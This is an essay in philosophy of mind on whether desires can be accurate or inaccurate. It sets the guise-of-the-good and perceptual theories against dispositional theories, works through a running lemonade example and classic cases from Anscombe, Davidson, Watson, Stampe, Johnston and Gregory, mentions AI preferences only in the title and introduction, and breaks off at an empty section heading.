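# Desire as seeming good: accuracy conditions, debunking and the preferences of trained AI

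## What it would mean for a desire to be accurate

Philosophers disagree about what kind of state desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory explains desire in terms of dispositions to act, so that to want water is to be ready to do whatever one thinks will get it. On a rival theory, to want something is to evaluate it positively. Lauria and Deonna's *Introduction* (2017) to a collection of essays on desire traces this view back at least to Aristotle. The view is closely related to the guise of the good, the thesis that whatever we desire, or do intentionally, we in some way take to be good.

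If the rival theory is right, a desire might be mistaken in roughly the way a perception can be, and learning where it came from might be a reason to stop trusting it. If the theory is wrong, a desire never contained anything to trust. The question applies to ordinary human appetites and, more recently, to AI systems, whose preferences come from training that their developers set up.

Suppose that on a warm afternoon Mira craves a lemonade with far more sugar than most people could stand. She drifts towards the fridge, the thought of the lemonade pleases her and keeps coming back, and drinking it strikes her as a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these is the desire itself and which only tend to accompany it.

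### Content and attitude

The content of Mira's craving is that she drinks the lemonade soon. Her attitude is the relation she stands in to that content. She could have a different attitude to the same content, such as believing that she will drink the lemonade, dreading it, or idly picturing it. Daniel Friedrich, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), compares this distinction between content and attitude with one in speech. Telling someone that Sam smokes and ordering Sam to smoke involve the same man and the same habit, but anyone who knew only the man and the habit would have missed something essential.

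Everyday talk leaves the content of a desire vague. When we say that Mira wants lemonade, we mention only the drink, but an unopened bottle in her bag does not give her what she wants, and neither does a glass of lemonade next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cases like these to support the common assumption that desires are for states of affairs, such as drinking a certain thing in the near future.

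If wanting something involves taking it to be good, the goodness could belong either to the content of the desire or to the way the desire presents that content. Boswell (2018) sets out both options in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*. On the first, Mira's craving represents that drinking the lemonade would be good, and has the same kind of standing as a belief or a perception. On the second, the content is only that Mira drinks the lemonade, and her wanting presents this as good. The second option treats desire and goodness like belief and truth. To believe that it is raining is to take this to be true, but the content of the belief is only that it is raining. If the content also had to include truth, then believing that it is raining would require believing that this is true, which would require believing that *that* is true, and so on forever.

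In *What is the attitude of desire?*, Kael McCormack argues that a desire for something presents it as true that the thing is good. This puts the goodness in the desire's content, and a craving whose content includes "drinking would be good" can be false just as a belief can. If the goodness is in the attitude instead, it takes further argument to show that the craving can be inaccurate at all. Friedrich, who holds that the goodness is in the attitude, thinks the craving cannot be inaccurate.

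### Satisfaction and accuracy

Mira's craving might go right in two ways. The first is that she gets what she wants. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) states the standard account, on which a desire is satisfied exactly when its content comes about. Mira's craving is satisfied if she drinks the lemonade soon, whether or not the drink does her any good.

The second is accuracy. Graham Oddie, who defends the evaluative theory in *The Nature of Desire*, defines it this way: a representation of a thing as having some value is accurate if and only if the thing has that value. So Mira's craving is accurate only if it represents drinking the lemonade as good and drinking it is good. Most of the dispute is about whether desires represent things as good.

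A desire can be accurate without being satisfied, or the reverse. Suppose Mira has diabetes, her blood sugar has dropped dangerously, and the fridge is empty. If her craving represents a sweet drink as good, it is accurate even though it goes unsatisfied. Suppose instead that she is well and gets her lemonade, but it turns out to be a warm syrup that neither pleases her nor quenches her thirst. Her craving was then inaccurate, even though she satisfied it.

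The second case needs all that detail because the bar for accuracy is low. On Oddie's view, a desired thing appears good "in some way or other", and a lemonade that tastes nice is good in a way, even if it is bad for the teeth. Many unwise desires therefore count as accurate. A desire is inaccurate only when its object lacks the good it seemed to have.

A desire can be worth having even if it is inaccurate. Oddie discusses a demon who will bring about the worst possible outcome unless you desire that outcome. You then have good reason to desire it, if you can. But the outcome is still terrible, so a desire that presents it as good is inaccurate.

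Some philosophers prefer to ask when a desire is *correct*. Mulligan (2007), in *Intentionality, Knowledge and Formal Objects*, lists such conditions for many attitudes. For example, admiring something is correct if and only if it is admirable, and desiring to do something is correct if and only if one ought to do it. (His condition for desire uses "ought" where Oddie's uses "good".) He also argues that mental states do not, in general, represent their own correctness conditions. A creature with no concept of value might still admire a graceful gesture. If he is right, a desire can be incorrect without misrepresenting anything, much as a handshake can be inappropriate at a funeral without misrepresenting anything. Showing that desires can be fitting or unfitting is therefore not enough to show that they represent anything as good.

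### Direction of fit

People who think that desires can't be accurate or inaccurate usually appeal to a metaphor, direction of fit. If Mira believes that there is lemonade in the fridge and there is none, she ought to give up the belief. It would be absurd to buy lemonade just to make the belief true. If she *wants* there to be lemonade in the fridge and there is none, it makes sense to buy some, and the empty shelf gives her no reason to stop wanting it. As Lauria and Deonna put the standard idea, a mismatch calls for changing the belief in the first case and the world in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands, and reports no consensus on what the metaphor means literally. The comparison still shows why the metaphor is appealing, since people can disobey a command but don't call it false.

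A defender of the evaluative theory would naturally reply that they doubt the metaphor settles the matter, and that is a good reply.

The direction-of-fit metaphor concerns whether the world matches the content of Mira's craving, which is that she drinks. Whether drinking would be good is a separate question, and there the mind would have to fit the world, as Mulligan says of correctness in general. The same craving could therefore have both a satisfaction condition, that Mira drinks, and an accuracy condition, that drinking would be good.

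Friedrich argues, without relying on the metaphor, that desires strictly speaking have no correctness conditions. Suppose someone wants there to be flowers on her grave. If she *believed* that this would be desirable, other people could press her for grounds, but if she merely wants it, she can answer that this is what she wants. Friedrich also finds no failing in a desire for something of no value, whereas a false belief or an illusion does involve a failing.

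The shrug is weaker evidence than it seems, because people don't have to give grounds for how things look to them either, and looks can be inaccurate. Friedrich's other point is harder to answer because it rests on a judgement about cases that his opponents don't share. They think that a desire for something worthless does misrepresent it, even if the misrepresentation is harmless.

### Seeming and believing

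The Müller-Lyer illusion shows how a state can be inaccurate when the person in it makes no mistake. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards, which make it look longer. Someone who measures the lines will believe that they are equal, but the second will still look longer to them.

That leftover look is a seeming, a state in which things appear a certain way to someone whether or not she believes they are that way. An evaluative seeming is one in which something appears good or bad. Oddie argues that how good something seems to a person can differ from how good she believes it is, just as how something looks can differ from what she believes about it. She may know that drink or bias is distorting how good things appear to her. She may also believe a critic who recommends a film, though the film doesn't appeal to her. Mira can read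 the label, decide that nothing about the lemonade would be good for her, and crave it as much as before. The perceptual view holds that desires are evaluative seemings, similar to perceptions. Dennis Stampe stated it clearly in 1987, when he described wanting as a kind of perception.

Seemings also differ from imaginings in that they give you reason to believe something. Boswell points out that seeing the philosopher John Rawls in the doorway gives you a reason to believe he is there, though further evidence could overturn it, while imagining him there gives you none. The perceptual view holds that desire is like seeing in this respect. If this view is right, Mira's craving gives her some reason to believe that drinking the lemonade would be good, and desires in general are a source of evidence about value.

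We would equally expect her craving to persist whether desires were seemings or stubborn dispositions, so its persistence does not prove that they are seemings. Blushing also persists in people who know they have nothing to be embarrassed about, and a blush does not represent anything as good or bad.

### Desire as a disposition

On the version of the dispositional view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as more sophisticated, for Mira to want the lemonade is for her to be disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to lead to her drinking it. She can have this disposition without acting on it, for example if she is asleep or wants something else more. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who argue against evaluative theories in *The Nature of Desire*, include readiness to perform mental acts as well as bodily ones, and they allow that a desire may involve further dispositions.

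A desire of this kind can still lead to trouble. If Mira drinks from a glass that she believes holds lemonade, but it holds brine, her belief about the glass is false. The disposition can also be harmful or conflict with her other aims. But it cannot be inaccurate, because it does not represent the drink as good.

### What a debunking argument needs

Suppose now that Mira learns something about her craving. A tablet that she started taking last week produces sugar cravings in everyone who takes it, regardless of whether sugar would do them any good. Should she think differently about the lemonade? A debunking argument says yes, and its general form is short:

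1. A state represents something as being so, and a person relies on it as support for believing that it is so.
2. The process that produced the state would have produced it whether or not the thing was so.
3. Therefore, once the person knows this, the state no longer supports the belief.

A process of the kind in the second line is off-track, meaning that its outputs do not depend on the truths they are supposed to represent. The conclusion undercuts the support for a belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. Someone who learns how the fins change the apparent length of lines should stop judging such lines by eye, but the next pair she sees might really be unequal. Likewise, the news about the tablet does not show that the lemonade would be bad for Mira.

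Oddie works through a case of this kind, building on an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A demon has planted a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on every radio within reach. He sees nothing good in it and does not enjoy it. Radiowoman behaves identically, but a playing radio seems good to her, and she feels drawn to it. Suppose the demon gave her this desire too. If she finds out, Oddie says, she should give her desires no more weight than someone who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion gives to the apparent difference in the lines' lengths. Radioman could learn the same history and have nothing to reconsider, because he never took his impulse as a sign that radios ought to be on.

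The argument therefore needs a state that can be inaccurate, since without one it has no first line. A mere disposition can still be evidence of something, however, as a rash is evidence of an allergy. Mira might have reasoned that she needed sugar because people who crave it usually do, and the tablet undermines that inference even if her craving represents nothing. But in that case the tablet discredits a belief she based on a fact about herself. It doesn't discredit the craving, because the craving had no standing of its own.

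The second line of argument depends on what goodness is. Oddie stresses that the perceptual view is neutral on this. If things are good simply because people desire them, the tablet that gave Mira her craving also helped make the lemonade good, so it is hard to call the process off-track. If nothing is good at all, every desire is inaccurate and its history hardly matters. The argument is strongest if the goodness of the drink is at least partly independent of her wanting it.

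Mira therefore can't tell what the news about the tablet means for her until she knows whether her craving is a seeming, which can be wrong about the lemonade, or a disposition, which is neither right nor wrong about anything.

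## Before 1987: wanting as judging good, and the counterexamples

The idea that a craving is like a perception is fairly recent. On an older and simpler version of the evaluative theory, Mira wants the lemonade because she judges that drinking it would be good. Plato wrote that every soul pursues the good, and Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, points to a related claim about desire in the *Meno*, where Socrates argues that people who go after harmful things have mistaken them for good ones. On this view, if the lemonade is bad for Mira, her craving rests on a false belief, and correcting the belief ought to end the craving.

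Aristotle's ethics starts from the thought that we always seek what seems good to us, as Francesco Orsi recounts in his survey *The Guise of the Good*. Aquinas and other medieval philosophers turned this into a maxim, which Kant quoted in 1788 as "the old formula of the Schools". Orsi's *The modern guise of the good* gives the formula as the claim that we desire nothing except under the guise of the good, and are averse to nothing except under the guise of the bad. Kant restated it more narrowly, as a claim about what we will "under the direction of reason". On one reading, his version allows that people can act without seeing any good in what they do.

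Thomas Hobbes had already reversed the formula in 1651, holding that a man calls something good because he wants it. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, notes that this keeps the thesis true but conflicts with the traditional reason for holding it, which was that desire has a partly independent aim, much as belief aims at the truth. If Hobbes is right, "good" is only Mira's word for whatever she craves, so her craving can't be inaccurate.

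After Kant, Orsi says, the doctrine fell into relative obscurity until Elizabeth Anscombe published *Intention* in 1957.

### The saucer of mud

Anscombe thought that intentional actions are those to which a certain question "Why?" applies, one that asks for the agent's reason. Someone who has shot a sheriff could answer it with "to avoid arrest", but not with "because I put enough pressure on the trigger". She thought that wanting invites a similar question, and that the questioning can go on until the person gives what she called a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is desirable about the thing they want.

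Anscombe imagined a man who comes up to you and says he wants a saucer of mud. You ask what for, and he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. You would probably try to find out what he sees in it. Suppose he then says that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, and that he happens to want this. Anscombe called that answer "fair nonsense".

The man's trouble isn't that mud is an odd thing to want. A potter could want some, and so could a child making pies. But he refuses to say that the mud is desirable in any respect, and Anscombe's point is that without such a respect we no longer understand what he means by "want". Defenders of the guise of the good take this as evidence that wanting involves seeing some good in what one wants. (Orsi's survey adds that scholars dispute whether Anscombe herself accepted the thesis in this form.)

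Tenenbaum finds the example hard to assess, because a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs. People can't "believe a saucer of mud" either, and nobody draws conclusions about belief from that. But the example is easily fixed by having the man want to *hold* a saucer of mud, and other philosophers have produced cases without the flaw. Joseph Raz imagined someone who wants to count blades of grass, and someone who wants to drink coffee for the love of Sophocles. Warren Quinn's man who turns on radios, the model for Oddie's Radioman, is a similar case.

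None of these cases settles the matter. An opponent can say that the desires are bizarre but coherent, and a dispositional theorist can add that the man is ready to do what will get him the mud, and that wanting is nothing more than such readiness. The cases give us some reason to doubt that reply, because most of us feel that we are still missing something about the man after hearing about his readiness. We might be missing the good he sees in mud, or just an explanation of how he came to be like this.

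### Davidson's principle

Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who did most to revive the thesis alongside Anscombe, reached it by analysing practical reasoning. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, quotes Davidson's example of a cook who wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage will do it. Davidson wanted to set this out as an inference whose conclusion favours adding the sage. But nothing interesting follows from "I improve the taste of the stew" and "adding sage will improve the taste". If the desire is stated as "it is desirable to improve the taste", the cook can conclude that adding sage is desirable. Davidson therefore held that the natural way to express a desire is as a value judgement.

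Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. Adults presumably teach that concept by disciplining wants that children already have. Davidson could avoid the objection by saying that the judgement only *expresses* the desire and need not be in the child's mind. But then, Velleman replies, a person can have the desire without grasping the judgement, and the judgement can't be what guides him.

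Davidson's best-known principle on the subject, from a 1970 paper on weakness of will, is that someone who judges that it would be better to do one thing than another also wants to do it more. If Mira judges that water would be better than lemonade, for example, she wants the water more. The principle is easily confused with the guise of the good, which runs in the opposite direction and on which, if Mira wants lemonade, she takes it to be good in some way.

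The principle does rule out her wanting the lemonade more than the water while judging the water better. But Tenenbaum points out that she may want the lemonade more while thinking the drinks equally good, or while having no view about them. So the principle never requires her to see anything good in lemonade, which is what the guise of the good requires.

The principle also looks false as stated, since people often think one thing better and want another more. Davidson admitted that it looks false but maintained that it must be true on some natural reading. In support of Davidson, Tenenbaum points out that if Mira judges water better overall and drinks water, nobody needs to ask what else moved her. But Tenenbaum thinks this supports only a weaker claim, that in normal cases someone who judges an action good overall has at least some desire to do it.

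Davidson accounted for weakness of will by separating two judgements. Mira may judge that water is better, all things considered, but also judge without qualification that lemonade is better, and act on the second judgement. She is then irrational, but her action still follows one of her judgements about what is better.

### Wanting what one does not think good

*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, and a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. Watson says it is "just false" that the player values his opponent's injury or that the mother values her child's death. If they listed their options and gave each a value, these acts would get no positive value, not even a small one outweighed by other considerations.

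Watson compares two men who abstain from sex to distinguish his cases, in which someone sees no good in what he wants, from the common experience of giving up something you see some good in. One man has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, though he admits that he is losing something. The other thinks that his sexual inclinations are the devil's work, and from his standpoint he loses nothing by abstaining. A defender of the thesis might say that even the second man must admit that sex would be pleasant. In reply, Watson concedes that such cases may be rare, apart from passing urges, but he doubts that pleasure is good regardless of what one takes pleasure in. He adds that if the only reason to satisfy a desire is that it would stop bothering you, then you have a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower might work as well as sex for that purpose.

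Watson holds that to think something good is already to want it, so he accepts a weak form of Davidson's claim. But he denies that wanting something involves thinking it good, or that we want things in proportion to how good we think they are. He calls desires "mute on the question of what is good".

Watson's cases refute the view that a desire is, or requires, a belief that its object is good, unless a defender of that view insists that the mother believes it would be good to drown her child. But the object may still *seem* good to the person who wants it. Tenenbaum treats the squash player's urge as a practical analogue of the Müller-Lyer illusion, drawing on Stampe's view. Watson does not consider this possibility when he describes the cases, and his claim that the player values nothing in the injury is compatible with it.

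### Wanting the bad

In his *Confessions*, Augustine recalls stealing pears with a group of boys and says he had no motive for his wickedness "except wickedness itself". *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear* notes that he carefully rules out ordinary motives. The pears weren't tempting in colour or flavour, and the boys knew they could get much better ones. Augustine seems to have wanted to steal them *because* it was bad, whereas the squash player wanted something in spite of its badness.

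Milton's Satan makes the same choice on a larger scale when he cries "Evil be thou my Good" in *Paradise Lost*. Anscombe thought one could still ask him what the good of evil is. He might answer that it leaves his will free and unsubmissive, in which case he wants evil for the sake of liberty. Velleman replies that this is "a rather sappy Satan", who turns out to love the good after all. On Velleman's reading, Satan wants what he correctly thinks isn't worth wanting.

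A defender of the thesis could prefer Anscombe's Satan, so Velleman supports his reading by comparing desire with belief. To believe something, he says, you have to accept it with the aim of getting the truth right, whereas in fantasy you treat something as true without minding whether it is. So you can't believe a proposition presented to you as false, such as "I am five inches taller than I really am". If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, you couldn't want something under the description "not worth wanting". But people do want things under that description when they feel silly, self-destructive or desperate. Velleman concludes that desire doesn't aim at the good, and suggests that it aims at the attainable, since we can wish for what we think impossible but can't desire it. In his view, a desire gives you no more justification for acting than a fantasy does.

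He argues that even acting for a reason doesn't require seeing good in the action. A man in despair smashes some crockery. He isn't doing it to feel better, because trying to feel better strikes him as absurd. The worthlessness of smashing things is part of his reason for doing it, and if it looked like a good idea he would make a point of not doing it.

Velleman uses his comparison to argue against Stampe as well as the belief version. He takes Stampe to hold that a desire represents its object as something that would be good if it came about. But the comparison is less convincing against this view, because a seeming can conflict with what a person thinks in a way that a belief can't. An act could seem good to someone who has the thought "this is worthless" firmly in mind, just as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to someone who has measured them.

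If Augustine wanted the pears because stealing them was wrong, a defender of seemings still has to say that the wrongness itself made the theft look good, which starts to sound like the sappy Satan again. Augustine and Satan are therefore harder cases for the later view than the squash player is.

### Judging good without wanting

Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) also contains cases of people who want things they think bad, but its most influential cases are of people who have no desire for what they judge good. Someone who is depressed, or has the listlessness that medieval writers called accidie, may still judge that seeing friends would be good, that her work matters, and that the garden needs attention, but have no desire to act on any of these judgments.

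Such people are counterexamples to the claim that anyone who judges something good also desires it. They count against Davidson's principle and against Watson's view that to think a thing good is already to want it. They also count against the weaker claim that Tenenbaum offers in place of Davidson's principle, unless depression falls outside the "normal cases". But they are not counterexamples to the guise of the good itself, which holds that people want only what they take to be good, because a person who wanted nothing would still satisfy it.

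They do make trouble for the view that desires and appearances of goodness are the same thing, since that view implies that people desire whatever seems good to them. A weak-willed person at least finds some lesser good attractive, but Tenenbaum (2007), in *Evaluation without Motivation*, admits that it would be implausible to say that the good of "staying put" has won over the listless person. He answers that she regards certain ways of seeing value as conditional on her circumstances. A widower, for example, might think that the pleasures of travel are good only if his wife is there to share them. Travel brochures might still appeal to him in a way, but he no longer takes their appeal as any indication of what is good for him to pursue.

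### How much of the thesis survives

Defenders can also limit the thesis to intentional action. The squash player only *wants* to hit his opponent, so he is not a counterexample to this narrower thesis. If he did hit him in a rage, Schueler reports in *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, Raz would say that the action was less than fully intentional. Raz (2016) likewise argues in *The Guise of the Bad* that acting under the guise of the bad, so far as anyone can do it, doesn't contradict the thesis. But Raz's thesis is about what people intend and do, and the strange appeal that evil has for Satan is presumably a desire, as Orsi's survey notes. Narrowing the thesis in this way therefore leaves out desire, the state whose accuracy is in dispute.

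Another way to weaken the claim linking desire to the good is to read it as a generalization that allows exceptions, like "birds lay eggs", which is true although cocks don't. On this reading, a few perverse desires don't refute the claim, just as a few barren hens don't refute the one about birds. Orsi's survey objects that we can explain why a particular gull lays no eggs by pointing to its genes or its surroundings, but "rational agents" are not a species with natural conditions of life, so it is unclear what would explain the exceptions among them.

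Tenenbaum himself thinks arguing by example ends in stalemate. One side describes desires that make no sense unless the person sees some good in what they want, and the other describes people whose wants don't match their evaluations.

### The triviality dilemma

Someone determined to save the thesis can always find some good that the person saw in what they wanted. The squash player saw relief, Augustine saw the thrill of breaking a rule, and the man with the mud liked its coolness. After enough of these answers, "good" begins to seem to mean just whatever the person wanted.

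Velleman (1996) and Peter Railton (1997) pressed this worry as a dilemma, which Tenenbaum sets out. If "good" names something in particular, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people also aim at other things. If "good" means "whatever we aim at", the thesis is true but empty, because it means only that people aim at what they aim at.

Philip Clark (2001) replies that these are not the only options. He argues that everyone who reasons about what to do might have to aim at a good life, even though "a good life" is not defined as whatever such reasoning aims at. The phrase has "a semantic life of its own". People who disagree about whether a life of idle comfort is a good one have a real disagreement, which they can't settle by checking what each of them is aiming at.

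Tenenbaum replies that a purely formal notion of the good can still constrain practical reasoning without a theory of which things are good. Similarly, we can say that belief aims at the truth without having a list of truths, and this claim explains why there is something wrong with believing on too little evidence. If action aims at the good, there is likewise something wrong with acting on bad reasons. This doesn't follow if "good" means "whatever we aim at", because then nobody could fall short of the good by choosing the wrong aim.

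## Stampe, 1987: wanting as something like perceiving the good

If someone asks Mira why she is walking to the shop, she can answer that she wants a lemonade, and most people will accept this as a reason. In "The Authority of Desire", Dennis Stampe asked why they should. Her wanting a lemonade is a fact about her mind, and it isn't obvious why that should count in favour of going to the shop. He answered that wanting the lemonade is a state in which drinking it seems good to her.

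Some philosophers would say that wanting something gives us no reason to pursue it. Ruth Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (2004), describes a view on which my reason to go out for ice cream comes from the value of eating it, such as the pleasure, and wanting the ice cream doesn't create that value. People can enjoy exercise even when they had to be dragged to the gym.

But what people want seems to affect whether their behaviour makes sense from their own point of view. Alex Gregory, in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, imagines a man who keeps betting on horses. When a friend calls this irrational, he replies that he is running an experiment on how bookmakers treat regular customers and isn't after the money. Once we know what he wants, the bets no longer look irrational, even if we think the experiment is a waste of time.

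The strength of a desire seems to matter too. Gregory's Evita prefers adventure to beer and beer to caffeine, and she can climb in the Alps, tour a brewery or go to a café. Rationality requires her to climb. Touring the brewery would be irrational, but less so than going to the café.

### The man who turns on radios

On the dispositional view, Evita wants adventure because she is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring her adventure. The view predicts that she will head for the Alps, and it allows for lapses, such as when depression keeps her at home. But Gregory points out that it doesn't explain why staying at home would be *irrational*. Evita may also be disposed to squint in bright light, trip when distracted and overrate her own opinions. Squinting doesn't make her more rational, and overrating her opinions makes her less so.

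Warren Quinn's radio example, the model for Radioman, illustrates the problem. Quinn imagines a man who turns on any radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear anything. The man's state explains why he turns radios on and lets us predict what he will do when he sees others that are off, but it doesn't make turning them on even slightly sensible. We can also suppose that he will look for a plug or borrow batteries if he thinks that will get a radio playing, so he satisfies the more sophisticated definition of desire as well as the crude one.

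The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stampe's own counterexample to action-based theories, from 1986. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself disposes him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Some defenders of these theories would answer that a desire must have the *function* of producing actions, which the player's belief lacks. That answer handles the tennis player but not the radios, because Quinn's man could have a state whose whole function is to get radios turned on.

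Someone who thinks that desires create reasons could insist that Quinn's man has a tiny reason to turn on radios. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, describes how Mark Schroeder defends verdicts like this. According to Schroeder, we all have a reason to eat our cars, because they contain iron and we want to keep our iron levels up, but the reason is so slight that the claim sounds false. Iron is at least of some use to us, though, and Quinn's man gets nothing comparable from the radios.

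Gregory concludes from the radio case that the dispositional view is incomplete, but the case doesn't refute it. Desires might still be dispositions, but some further fact would have to explain why acting on these dispositions is rational when acting on others isn't. Stampe's proposal can be read as an account of what the radio man's state lacks.

### From wanting to seeming

Gregory treats Stampe and Quinn as sources of the same basic argument. With Stampe's preference for seemings over beliefs added, it goes roughly like this:

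1. Wanting something can make it rational to pursue it.
2. A mere disposition to bring something about can't make it rational to do so, as the radio man shows.
3. So there is more to wanting something than being disposed to bring it about.
4. The best explanation of the difference is that wanting something represents it as good.
5. Wanting something can't be the same as believing it good, because people want things they don't believe good and believe good things they don't want.
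6. Perceptions represent things as being a certain way whether or not we believe them, and it is reasonable to go along with them unless we have grounds for doubt.
7. So wanting something is best understood as a similar state, in which the thing seems good.

The fourth and seventh steps are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat them.

Stampe supported the fifth step with a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. I can consistently say that I believe something is good although it doesn't seem good to me, but not that I want it although it doesn't seem good to me. The first half of the test fits Stocker's depressed people, who judge that the garden needs attention and have no desire to see to it. The second half is less convincing, because the encyclopedia glosses "doesn't seem good" as "is not wanted", which makes the second statement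 contradict itself whatever wanting is. The test helps Stampe only if we have some idea, independent of wanting, of what it is for a thing to seem good.

On behalf of Stampe and Oddie, the encyclopedia answers the worry that goodness can't be perceived because it has no colour or shape. It says that perceiving goodness is more like seeing that someone looks like Mikhail Gorbachev than like seeing white light. An actor can still look like Gorbachev after you learn who he is, even though the resemblance isn't any single patch of colour.

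On Stampe's account, a belief that Mira will drink the lemonade represents her drinking it as something that will happen, while her craving represents it as something that would be good if it happened. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) quote Stampe's remark that desire satisfaction is "truth by a different name". Mira's craving is satisfied exactly when the belief is true, but whether the craving is accurate is a separate question.

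Stampe also defended a causal theory of representation, which suggests how a desire might get its content. On such a theory, a state represents whatever would cause it if nothing interfered with the process that normally produces it. A thermometer's reading represents the temperature because, in a working thermometer, the temperature sets the reading. Mira hasn't drunk the lemonade yet, so drinking it can't cause her craving. The cause would have to be some present condition that makes drinking it good, such as thirst or low blood sugar. Her craving would be faithful if such a condition produced it. If last week's tablet produced it instead, the craving would be unfaithful, though it would still be accurate by luck if her blood sugar happened to be low when the tablet took effect.

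### The squash player again

If to want something is for it to seem good to you, then hitting his opponent still seems good to Watson's squash player after he has judged it worthless, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. He can discount the urge without getting rid of it. If wanting something meant believing it is good, he would have to hold two contradictory beliefs about hitting his opponent.

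A follower of Stampe would also like to say that the player is tempted, whereas the man with the radios is merely pushed. This requires that the blow appeal to the player, and Watson's description doesn't settle whether it does or whether he just has an urge to swing his arm.

McCormack raises a similar question about Davidson's example of a person who wants to drink a can of paint. Drinking the paint may seem good to her when it isn't, or she may have only an urge, which doesn't represent the paint as anything. McCormack finds either diagnosis acceptable. But if defenders of the guise of the good could always pick the convenient one, they would never have to face a counterexample, so they need a way to tell a desire that misrepresents its object from an urge that doesn't represent it at all.

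### Johnston on appeal

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) offers a way to tell them apart. By "affect" he means being taken with something or repelled by it, and he argues that affect can reveal how appealing or repellent things really are. When it does, wanting the thing makes sense to the person who wants it, and she feels no need to justify wanting it.

Johnston compares this with hearing. If you suddenly became clairvoyant, and detailed convictions about what was happening in the next room came to you without any sights or sounds, you would wonder why you believed them. You normally wouldn't wonder if you heard the same events through the wall. Johnston thinks a desire for something that doesn't appeal to you at all would be puzzling in the way the clairvoyant's convictions are.

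His version of Quinn's case is a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, in someone who has no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. He then considers what else might be missing, apart from the appeal of turning knobs:

- The person may not judge that turning knobs is good in any way. But Johnston wants to put on weight, so he judges it good in one way to eat his fifth protein bar of the day, and as he chews he still wonders why on earth he is doing it.
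- The urge may bring no discomfort, and satisfying it may bring no pleasure. But adding both gives us something like a compulsion to wash one's hands, which is still baffling from the inside.
- The person may not endorse the urge. But an internet chess addict who wishes he could stop finds his own playing perfectly intelligible, because chess appeals to him.

The second reply matters for the dispositional view. Defenders of that view might hope to turn the radio man's state into a proper desire by adding dispositions to feel pleasure and discomfort. Johnston's hand-washer example suggests that this wouldn't be enough, though people who have never had such a compulsion may not trust their intuitions about it.

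He also describes the opposite condition. A lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time begins to hear his own words as if overhearing them in a bus station. He sincerely believes the course is valuable, but nothing about it appeals to him any more, and he has to force himself to finish the lecture.

The squash player could ask himself Johnston's question. If he relishes the thought of the blow landing, his desire represents it as appealing. If his arm tenses but he can't see what would be attractive about landing the blow, he has an urge like the one to turn doorknobs. He might not always be able to tell which he has, but the answer doesn't depend on which theory of desire he holds.

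The test is a problem for Stampe, because some ordinary desires may fail it. Johnston says that when he is hungry enough to eat anything and wolfs down Twinkies, he can feel a certain absurdity in what he is doing. He therefore distinguishes "affective desire", in which the object appeals to us, from the sheer arousal of an appetite. A defender of Stampe could reply that being fed seems good to the hungry man even if the Twinkies don't. If that reply fails, the perceptual view is true only of some desires.

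Johnston's view requires that affect disclose value. His opponents, whom he calls projectivists, think we project our feelings onto a world that contains no value. They might point out that ancestors who recoiled from waste and rotting carcasses would have caught fewer infections, so the feeling would have spread because it was useful, whether or not anything was really disgusting. Johnston answers that the same history fits the hypothesis that our ancestors were detecting something disgusting. A projectivist will say that the infections explain everything. Johnston replies that if we believed only in what appears in the most basic explanations, we would also have to give up believing in our common life with other animals, which projectivists assume in their own account.

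This is a fair defence of the possibility that disgust detects something, but it gives us little reason to think that it does. Johnston allows that a corrupt person might be completely absorbed in running a concentration camp, so activities can appeal to people without being good. He shows most convincingly that appeal makes our desires intelligible to us, but Stampe's argument was about what makes actions rational.

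### Betting on the longer line

Gregory thinks that if the argument from rational action supports any view on which desires represent things favourably, it supports the wrong version for Stampe's purposes. Suppose someone offers you a bet that one of the Müller-Lyer lines is longer. It looks longer, but you have measured them and know that they are equal. The fact that it looks longer does nothing to make taking the bet rational. Gregory argues that the same is true of appearances of value. If one option merely seems better than another, what it is rational for you to do depends on whether you accept that it is better.

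Gregory's other objection is that the perceptual view explains how desires could make *beliefs* rational, when we wanted to know how they make *actions* rational. If a wall looks red, it is rational to believe that it is red. So if desires were appearances of goodness, wanting to see a film should make it rational to believe that the film is good. But "because I want to see it" is a poor answer when someone asks why you think a film is good.

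Johnston's work suggests the reply that a desire at least makes an action intelligible. Gregory doubts this too. He finds it unintelligible for someone to bet on the longer-looking line while fully believing that the lines are equal. Even if he is wrong, an action can be both intelligible and irrational, for example when it results from a common human bias.

On Gregory's own view, desire-as-belief, to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. He combines this with a principle that almost everyone accepts in some form, that rationality favours doing what you believe you have reason to do, and concludes that rationality favours acting on your desires. He also argues that only beliefs can be irrational in the way that some desires are. Suppose you would rather take the train to a conference than fly, rather fly than stay at home, and rather stay at home than take the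 train. These preferences are irrational. But nobody is irrational just for being subject to an illusion, even one in which the first line looks longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. Someone who thinks desires are seemings would have to say that the irrationality lies in relying on all three preferences at once, which doesn't account for Gregory's claim that the preferences themselves are irrational.

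### Desires that count for nothing

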